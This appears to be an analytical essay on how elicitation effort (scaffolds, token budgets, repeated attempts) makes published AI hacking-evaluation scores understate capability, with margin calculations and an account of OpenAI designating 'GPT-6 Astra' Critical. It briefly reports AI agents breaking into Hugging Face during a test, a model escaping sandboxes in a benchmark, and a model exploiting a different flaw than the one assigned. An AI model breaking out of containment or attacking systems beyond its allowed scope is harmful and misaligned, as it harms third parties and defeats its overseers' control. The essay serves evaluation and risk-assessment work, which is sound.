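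*BypassGym* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested small models from 2026 against security software that protects individual computers. It found that a scaffold's value depended on the model, and that more reasoning effort alone did not reliably help. These results don't support a steady decline in scaffold gains, although all the models were small.

### Evidence from outside hacking

Before Starace compared scaffolds on GAIA, he registered a prediction that stronger models would depend less on them. He used three Anthropic models of increasing ability, along with one each from Google and OpenAI. For Anthropic's models, the differences between the best and worst of three scaffolds were:

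| Model | Easier tasks (Level 1) | Harder tasks (Level 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 points | 28 points |

The prediction held on the easier tasks but failed on the harder ones, where Opus scored 56% with the worst scaffold and 84% with the best, about a fourfold increase in its odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed small differences between scaffolds at both difficulty levels (4 and 6 points), so the pattern isn't general.

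Three features of the study weaken its case against a plateau. The plain ReAct scaffold had no text editor and a different web tool from the other two scaffolds, so the comparison mixes the effects of the loop and the tools. The table also excludes runs affected by a fault in Anthropic's interface. If those runs count as failures, the differences on the harder tasks are 20, 10 and 14 points, and Opus is no longer the most sensitive of the three models. Finally, Starace switched off the models' extended reasoning, which might have let them plan without help.

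Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covers 18 models and eight sets of tasks, none of them in hacking. After adjusting for cost and for differences between the sets of tasks, they found that the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model. Adjusting for cost may have understated the effect of the model, because stronger models tend to be more expensive and the adjustment removes part of the difference between them. Specialist scaffolds may also be fitted too closely to their tasks.

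In the strongest cases, a specialist scaffold reached the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. So a scaffold that no longer raises a model's best score may still let an attacker afford many more attempts. Gundlach and colleagues expect scaffolds to remain important or become more so, but they concede that they can't tell from their data how scaffold gains have changed over time.

Scaffolds with similar scores can also make a strong model work quite differently. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Opus 4.5 looked at images at a rate of 3% with Claude Code and 62% with CORE-Agent. Someone who tries several scaffolds may solve more tasks than any one of them would, as Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues did with four.

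### How budget gains can grow while scaffold gains shrink

AISI and Irregular found that newer models make better use of large token budgets in hacking tests. This is consistent with the plateau view, because the same improvement in a model can make a scaffold less useful and a large budget more useful. For example, a newer model that keeps track of its plan doesn't need the scaffold reminders that help a more forgetful older model. It can also use extra tokens to carry out a long attack, whereas the older model would waste them repeating the same steps.

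In the following invented example, each model tries the same tasks in three ways:

| Set-up | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain scaffold, 2 million tokens | 20% | 40% |
| Elaborate scaffold, 2 million tokens | 35% | 44% |
| Plain scaffold, 50 million tokens | 23% | 65% |
| Gain from the scaffold | 15 points | 4 points |
| Gain from the budget | 3 points | 25 points |

The gain from the scaffold falls from 15 points with the older model to 4 with the newer one, which fits the plateau view. But the elicitation gap has grown. A tester who publishes the plain, low-budget score understates what the older model can achieve by at least 15 points, and what the newer one can achieve by at least 25.

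Test results show that the gains from a larger budget can grow as models improve. In *ExploitGym*, a longer time limit helped Mythos Preview far more than the older Claude Opus 4.6. METR's test with 32 million tokens points the other way, but it involved software tasks and one model, Opus 4.5, so it gives little reason to assume that a hacking test can safely use a small budget.

Testers who raise the token budget still need to pay attention to the scaffold. A feature such as AISI's compaction tool may add nothing at 2 million tokens but be essential at 50 million, so testers who compare scaffolds at a low budget can miss the features that matter most to newer models.

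### Why gains look smaller near 100%

Because of the ceiling effect, a stronger model can gain fewer percentage points even if the scaffold helps it just as much. Suppose a scaffold multiplies the odds of success by *R*. A model that scored *p* will then score

$$p^{*}=\frac{Rp}{1-p+Rp}$$

With *R* equal to 4, the gain depends heavily on the starting score:

| Score before | Score after | Gain in points |
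|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 12 |
| 20% | 50% | 30 |
| 50% | 80% | 30 |
| 80% | 94% | 14 |
| 95% | 99% | 4 |

The gain is largest when the starting score is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+\sqrt{R}}$$

or 33% in this case. If successive models score 5%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 95% with the plain scaffold, the same fourfold improvement will seem to grow at first and then fade away. A researcher who tested only the last three models would see the gain fall from 30 points to 4 and might conclude that scaffolds had stopped mattering.

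Some apparent support for the plateau view comes from tests where scores are already so high that a better scaffold can add little. In Palisade's first competition, 17 hours of preparation did as well as 500 on a nearly solved set of challenges. On XBOW's challenges, plain Codex with GPT-5.5 leaves 8 of 104 unsolved in each pass. A scaffold that halved those failures would roughly double the odds of success but add less than 4 percentage points to the score.

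Odds are not always the better measure, however. For an attacker who cares only about targets as easy as these, 4 more successes in 104 attempts is a small benefit. But a small gain on easy targets does not imply a small gain on harder ones. On tasks where GPT-5.5 starts at 33%, the same doubling of its odds would add about 17 points.

### Tasks hard enough for both models

To test the plateau view fairly, researchers can run an older and a newer model with each of two scaffolds. The tasks must be hard enough that the stronger model scores well below 100% even with the better scaffold, but not so hard that the weaker model scores almost nothing, because its odds ratio would then depend on one or two successes. Researchers should also repeat the comparison at a larger budget, in case the better scaffold needs it.

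They can then calculate each model's odds ratio and divide the newer model's by the older model's:

$$Q=\frac{\text{odds ratio for the newer model}}{\text{odds ratio for the older model}}$$

A *Q* below 1 supports the plateau view, and a *Q* above 1 means the newer model gains more from the scaffold. If the scaffold raises the older model from 20% to 50% and the newer one from 40% to 73%, both odds ratios are about 4, so *Q* is about 1 and the scaffold helps both models equally.

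Such a test needs many runs. With the scores in this example and 200 independent runs of each combination, the 95% margin of error on *Q* is a factor of about 1.8 in either direction. The test could then only just detect a fall in the odds ratio from 4 to 2. With 60 runs, the number of tasks in *SWE-Test*, the margin is a factor of about 3. (Comparing results task by task could narrow it somewhat.)

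Comparing time horizons, as METR does, also reduces the ceiling problem because a time horizon, unlike a percentage, has no maximum. This holds only if the set includes tasks long enough to challenge the newest models. Comparing the time horizons of Claude Code and ReAct on hacking tasks, with an older and a newer model, would test the plateau view much more directly than METR's software results do.

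Among studies of hacking, those by Deng and colleagues and by Shi and colleagues come closest to a fair test. In Deng and colleagues' results, comparing the best and worst scaffolds gives a *Q* of about 0.8 when GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o, and about 0.9 when GPT-5.2 does. These values slightly favour a plateau, but the best and worst scaffolds were not the same for every model. In Shi and colleagues' results for the two GLM models, *Q* is about 0.4 with feedback and about 5 without it. Both values depend on GLM-5.1's single success with Terminus 2, so more runs could easily change them.

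## Turning the evidence into a margin on a published score

Gains from elicitation vary so much between models and tasks that no fixed correction suits every published score. A reader or regulator can still work out a range for one particular score:

- Name the actor, including its money, time and kind of target.
- List the kinds of effort that this actor could make and the testers did not.
- Take a gain for each kind of effort from the most similar tests available.
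- Allow for overlap between the gains.
- Widen the range for sampling error and other doubts.

### Naming the actor

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think-tank CSIS, recommends measuring what a model adds to the skills, money and access an actor already has. It also asks testers to disclose the limits of their results instead of publishing bare scores. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats time as a resource too. A patient attacker can study a target, wait for a good moment and learn from failed attempts, so a short test understates what that attacker could do.

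Take an invented assessment in which a closed model scores 30% on 100 private tasks. It had one attempt at each, 2 million tokens per attempt and a plain scaffold, and the testers had switched its safeguards off. The actor is a criminal group with $100,000 and a good programmer. Assume that:

- the group has found a way around the safeguards
- it attacks copies of programs on its own computers, so it can make ten attempts at each target
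- it can afford 50 million tokens per attempt
- it can install and adapt any public scaffold
- it cannot retrain the model

The budget is realistic, since ten attempts at each of 100 targets would cost $10,000 at AISI's average of $10 per run with a limit of 50 million tokens. The last assumption may not hold for long. AISI estimates that one open-weight model trails the leading models in hacking by four to seven months, so a group willing to wait could soon retrain an open-weight model about as capable as today's leading ones. The range would then also need an allowance for fine-tuning.

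### Finding a gain for each kind of effort

Odds ratios are more suitable than percentage points here, because the comparison tests started from different scores. Each figure in this table is the factor by which the extra effort multiplied the odds of success:

| Untried effort | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer runs | 1.1 (Claude Opus 4.6, *ExploitGym*) | 1.8 (Mythos Preview, *ExploitGym*) | 3.9 (Mythos 5, *CryptanalysisBench*) |
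| Better scaffold | 1.0 (no gain) | 2.1 (GPT-5.5, *ExploitBench*) | 3.1 (Alias's model, Codex instead of CAI) |
| Ten attempts | 1.9 (GPT-4, InterCode-CTF) | 2.3 (GPT-4o, InterCode-CTF) | 3.0 (Qwen2.5, InterCode-CTF) |

The highest odds ratio for longer runs, 3.9, comes from *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), which tests whether models can break encryption schemes. When Anthropic's Mythos 5 had sixteen hours per task instead of two, it solved 47 of the 49 tasks in the first tier, up from 42. The ratio is unstable because the scores are close to 100%, and one more failure in the sixteen-hour runs would have reduced it to 2.6. The extra time would help an attacker even though, according to *CryptanalysisBench*, it let the model build and run attacks without giving it any new cryptanalytic ability.

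The example assumes that 25 times the tokens (50 million instead of 2 million) would help about as much as the longer runs did in the three tests, which gave the model only three or eight times as long. The low figure for scaffolds reflects cases such as D-CIPHER, which did worse than the older EnIGMA in one re-test. A group that tried such a scaffold would go back to the old one.

A comparison test can also show no gain because its setup prevented one. *Beyond Success Rate* capped DeepSeek v4 Pro's runs on Cybench at a low limit from the start. The model seemed to gain almost nothing from a larger budget, but the results don't show how it would perform with a high limit.

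### Why separate gains should not be added

The three high figures give gains of 33, 27 and 26 points when applied separately to a score of 30%. Adding all three gains would produce a score of 116%, which is too high because different kinds of effort often fix the same failures. A run that fails after one unlucky mistake might succeed with more tokens, a scaffold that catches the mistake or a second attempt, but the task counts only once.

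Gains can also combine to more than their sum. On Google's corrected memory corruption tests, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.26 with improved crash detection. Twenty attempts and Naptime each raised that score by 0.06 separately, but together they raised it by 0.29, far more than the 0.12 that adding the separate gains would have predicted.

A simple way to allow for overlap is to count the largest gain in full and only part of the others:

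$$\ln R=\ln R_1+\lambda\,(\ln R_2+\ln R_3)$$

*R* is the combined odds ratio, *R*<sub>1</sub> is the largest of the three individual odds ratios, and *R*<sub>2</sub> and *R*<sub>3</sub> are the other two. If λ is 0, the two smaller gains add nothing. If λ is 1, all three multiply the odds in full, and if it is above 1, they reinforce one another. The example assumes a λ of 0.5, which is a guess. On Google's memory corruption tests, λ would have been about 3.

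### The resulting range

A score of 30% means odds of about 0.43. The middle figures give a combined odds ratio of about 4.5, so the estimated score is 66%. The low figures give 46% and the high ones 84%.

With 100 tasks, the published score itself has a 95% margin of error of about 9 points either way. Starting from 21% at the low end and 39% at the high end widens the range to between 35% and 88%.

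This is not a 95% confidence interval, because the odds ratios come from a handful of tests, not a random sample. Researchers are also more likely to publish large gains, which may make the figures too high. But the figures could be too low if the group uses a method that none of the tests included.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. With λ at 1, the middle estimate rises from 66% to 79%. If the target locks the group out after one failure, the gain from repeated attempts disappears and the middle estimate falls to 55%.

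Testers can replace some of the assumptions with measurements. Running all 100 tasks once with 50 million tokens would cost about $1,000 at AISI's average price, and would show how much the larger budget helps this model on these tasks, which is much better evidence than a figure taken from *ExploitGym*.

### How developers allow for the gap

Developers rarely publish a range like this. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes the safety policies of members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Several policies have tiers of risk, and the lower tiers trigger safeguards well before the risk becomes intolerable. The tiers act as a safety buffer, because if a test understates a model's capability by less than the distance between two tiers, the developer will already have some protection in place.

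Nobody can say how large that buffer is, because the members define their cyber thresholds in words. Amazon's threshold, for example, refers to "material uplift", and Anthropic's to the ability to "significantly enhance or automate" destructive attacks. A regulator can't check whether a range of 35% to 88% crosses such a threshold without first deciding what score corresponds to it.

The Frontier Model Forum recommends basing decisions on several kinds of evidence, but says it is unclear which combination is enough. It also notes that developers have no standard elicitation methods, which makes their results hard to compare. Most policies focus on how much a model would help unskilled attackers and generally set no thresholds for its use by highly skilled ones. The Forum says skilled attackers may gain less from a model at first, but may also be able to do the most harm.

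METR's guidelines come closer to a numerical margin, because they let testers count failures with an easy fix as successes. OpenAI does something similar for refusals in its biology tests. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 63% on a set of laboratory questions, below OpenAI's warning level of 80%. Counting refusals as correct answers raises the score to 90%, which is above the warning level, even though this adjustment covers only one cause of underestimation.

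For other causes, testers usually give a warning without a number. Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, which covers GPT-5.2-Codex, says that finding the model's upper limit on long attack scenarios may require other scaffolds and elicitation methods. OpenAI calls its results for Astra a lower bound because fine-tuning, longer runs or different scaffolds could reveal more capability.

### The decision on GPT-6 Astra

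Critical is the level above High in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A model reaches Critical for hacking if, without human help, it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

According to OpenAI's report *GPT-5.3-Codex*, the company had already applied the safeguards for the level below, High, without definitive evidence that the model had reached it.

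On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It based this on preliminary tests and expert judgement. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of it as an agent.

Expressed as a range, the model's capability was still below the threshold at the low end but might have been above it at the high end. OpenAI took precautions because of the high end, which is sensible when a wrong guess could do serious harm, but precautions are expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. The company also paused some training for two weeks, partly because its agents had broken into the AI company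 Hugging Face during a test in July.

OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September. The system card, published two days later, gives most of the evidence:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench (analysing programs without source code), four attempts | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench (breaking out of protective software) | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber (real software and hardware), run by Irregular | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
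| CyScenarioBench (long attack scenarios), run by Irregular | 59% | 27% |

Astra also scored 100% on *ExploitBench*, but OpenAI suspected that the model had memorized some of the flaws from its training data. In one run it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and used a different one it recalled instead. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported.

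The most direct evidence came from long tests on a widely used browser and an operating system. Astra worked with the standard Codex scaffold and up to 64 helper agents, without ideas from OpenAI's experts. It took control of the operating system within 12 hours. After 29 hours, it broke into a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and it needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. OpenAI would have recorded a failure if it had stopped the browser test after a day.

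Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. That doesn't contradict OpenAI's result, because the targets were different and Irregular's account gives no time or token limits. But someone who had read only Irregular's report could have concluded that Astra was below Critical.

Once a model has succeeded, the decision depends on whether the success was genuine and meets the definition, and no longer on a margin for missed elicitation. OpenAI describes full attacks on two hardened targets, while the definition's first condition requires "many". The designation is reasonable given the strength of the other evidence, but it still involved judgement.

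### What a gap does to a trend

Each score can be far too low without affecting the trend across models. Suppose published time horizons double every *d* months, and the achievable horizon is always *R* times the published one. On a logarithmic chart, the achievable line is log<sub>2</sub> *R* doublings above the published one and has the same slope.

If the gap changes, so does the slope. Let log<sub>2</sub> *R* grow by *g* doublings a month. The true doubling time *d*\* is then given by

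$$\frac{1}{d^{*}}=\frac{1}{d}+g$$

If the published doubling time is six months and the gap doubles every two years, the true doubling time is 4.8 months. If testers instead improve their elicitation from one model to the next, part of the rise in published horizons comes from that improvement, and the models are improving more slowly than the chart suggests.

### Lyptus Research's cyber horizons

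The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports on a study by the non-profit Lyptus Research, with 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. The study found that models' time horizon, the length of hacking task they complete half the time, has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. GPT-5.3-Codex's time horizon was 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million.

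That is a factor of 3.4, or about ten months of progress at the recent rate. But some of the gain may come from second attempts. An unsigned summary, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, indicates that Lyptus re-ran only the tasks that GPT-5.3-Codex had failed. A second attempt at the old budget would raise the horizon to about 7.5 hours if doubling a task's length halves the odds of success, or to 4.8 hours if it cuts them to a quarter. Both estimates assume that attempts are independent. Real attempts often fail for the same reason each time, so the effect was probably smaller.

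Lyptus concludes that it is still underestimating the rate of progress. A large gap for one new model doesn't prove this, because older models might have gained just as much from more tokens. But AISI found that newer models benefit more from large budgets, which supports the conclusion. In the extreme case, if the extra tokens would have done nothing for models from early 2024, the doubling time over the following two years would be about 4 months instead of 5.7.

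An earlier study by the group's founder, *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025), used five existing sets of tasks and found a horizon of only 6 minutes for the best models of mid-2025. At the later growth rate, that horizon would have reached about 16 minutes by February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 appeared, but Lyptus measured about three hours for that model too. Most of the rise must therefore come from changes in the study or from unusually fast progress. *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (Peters, 2025) lists single-shot testing and the human time estimates among the first study's weaknesses, so better elicitation may explain only part of the difference.

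### AISI's revised doubling times

In November 2025 AISI estimated that cyber time horizons were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, measured at an 80% success rate with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

There is little sign that better elicitation caused this revision, although it could produce one of this size. If improvements in testing alone doubled the horizon over one year, an 8-month doubling time would appear to be 4.8 months. But AISI keeps to a simple scaffold and a fixed limit, although it doesn't state the limit behind the November estimate. No single model caused the revision either, since leaving any one out gives a doubling time of between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's separate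 tests on software tasks.

More elicitation probably doesn't explain the results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, because both faced the same limit. Their scores under the limit understate their ability. GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six tasks that take an expert more than eight hours, and it always solved the sixth once AISI removed the limit. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

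The elicitation gap can change from one model to the next even when the test set-up stays the same. If newer models need less help from a scaffold, testing with a simple scaffold understates their ability less than it did for older models, which makes the published trend too steep. If newer models gain more from extra tokens, a fixed token limit makes the trend too shallow. AISI's figures don't show the size of either effect.

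### Checking margins against later tests

A margin is a forecast, so later tests can show whether it was accurate. The tester would publish a range and a probability, such as an 80% chance that the named actor could reach a score between 35% and 88% within a year. Another team with similar resources would later re-test the same version of the model on the same tasks. Over many assessments, about 80% of the results should fall inside their ranges.

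Testers could pass that check by making every range enormous. A standard scoring rule for forecasts prevents this by penalising width as well as misses. For a range from *L* to *U* and a later result *x*, the penalty at 80% confidence is

$$(U-L)+10\max(L-x,0)+10\max(x-U,0)$$

A narrow range gets a lower penalty than a wide one only when it is right. If the later result is 60%, the range of 50% to 70% has a penalty of 20 and the range of 35% to 88% has a penalty of 53. If the result is 95%, which is outside both ranges, the narrow range has a penalty of 270 and the wide one 123.

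A re-test gives only a lower bound on what the actor could achieve. A result above the range proves that the margin was too small, but a result inside it could mean that the second team also missed something. The re-test also needs to use the same version of the model. Mythos Preview's success rate on "The Last Ones" rose from three runs in ten to six in ten, but AISI tested a newer version of the model the second time.

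The assessments by Meta, Google DeepMind, Reflection and OpenAI give warnings but no numerical ranges for their cyber scores, so nobody can score them this way. RAND's repeat of its hacking study doesn't help, because it changed both the model and the method.

However, the range in the invented example is too low for two older results. Its high figures multiply the odds of success by about 12. Applied to GPT-4o's original result on InterCode-CTF, with an allowance for sampling error, they give an upper limit of 89%, but Palisade's scaffold reached 93%. On Google's buffer overflow tests, they would raise GPT-4 Turbo's score from 2% to about 20%, but Naptime reached 71% on a single attempt. The 2% was scored with Meta's prompt, which did not allow the model to run any code. The comparison tests behind the range all began with a working agent, so they don't show how much a model gains when it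 first gets one.
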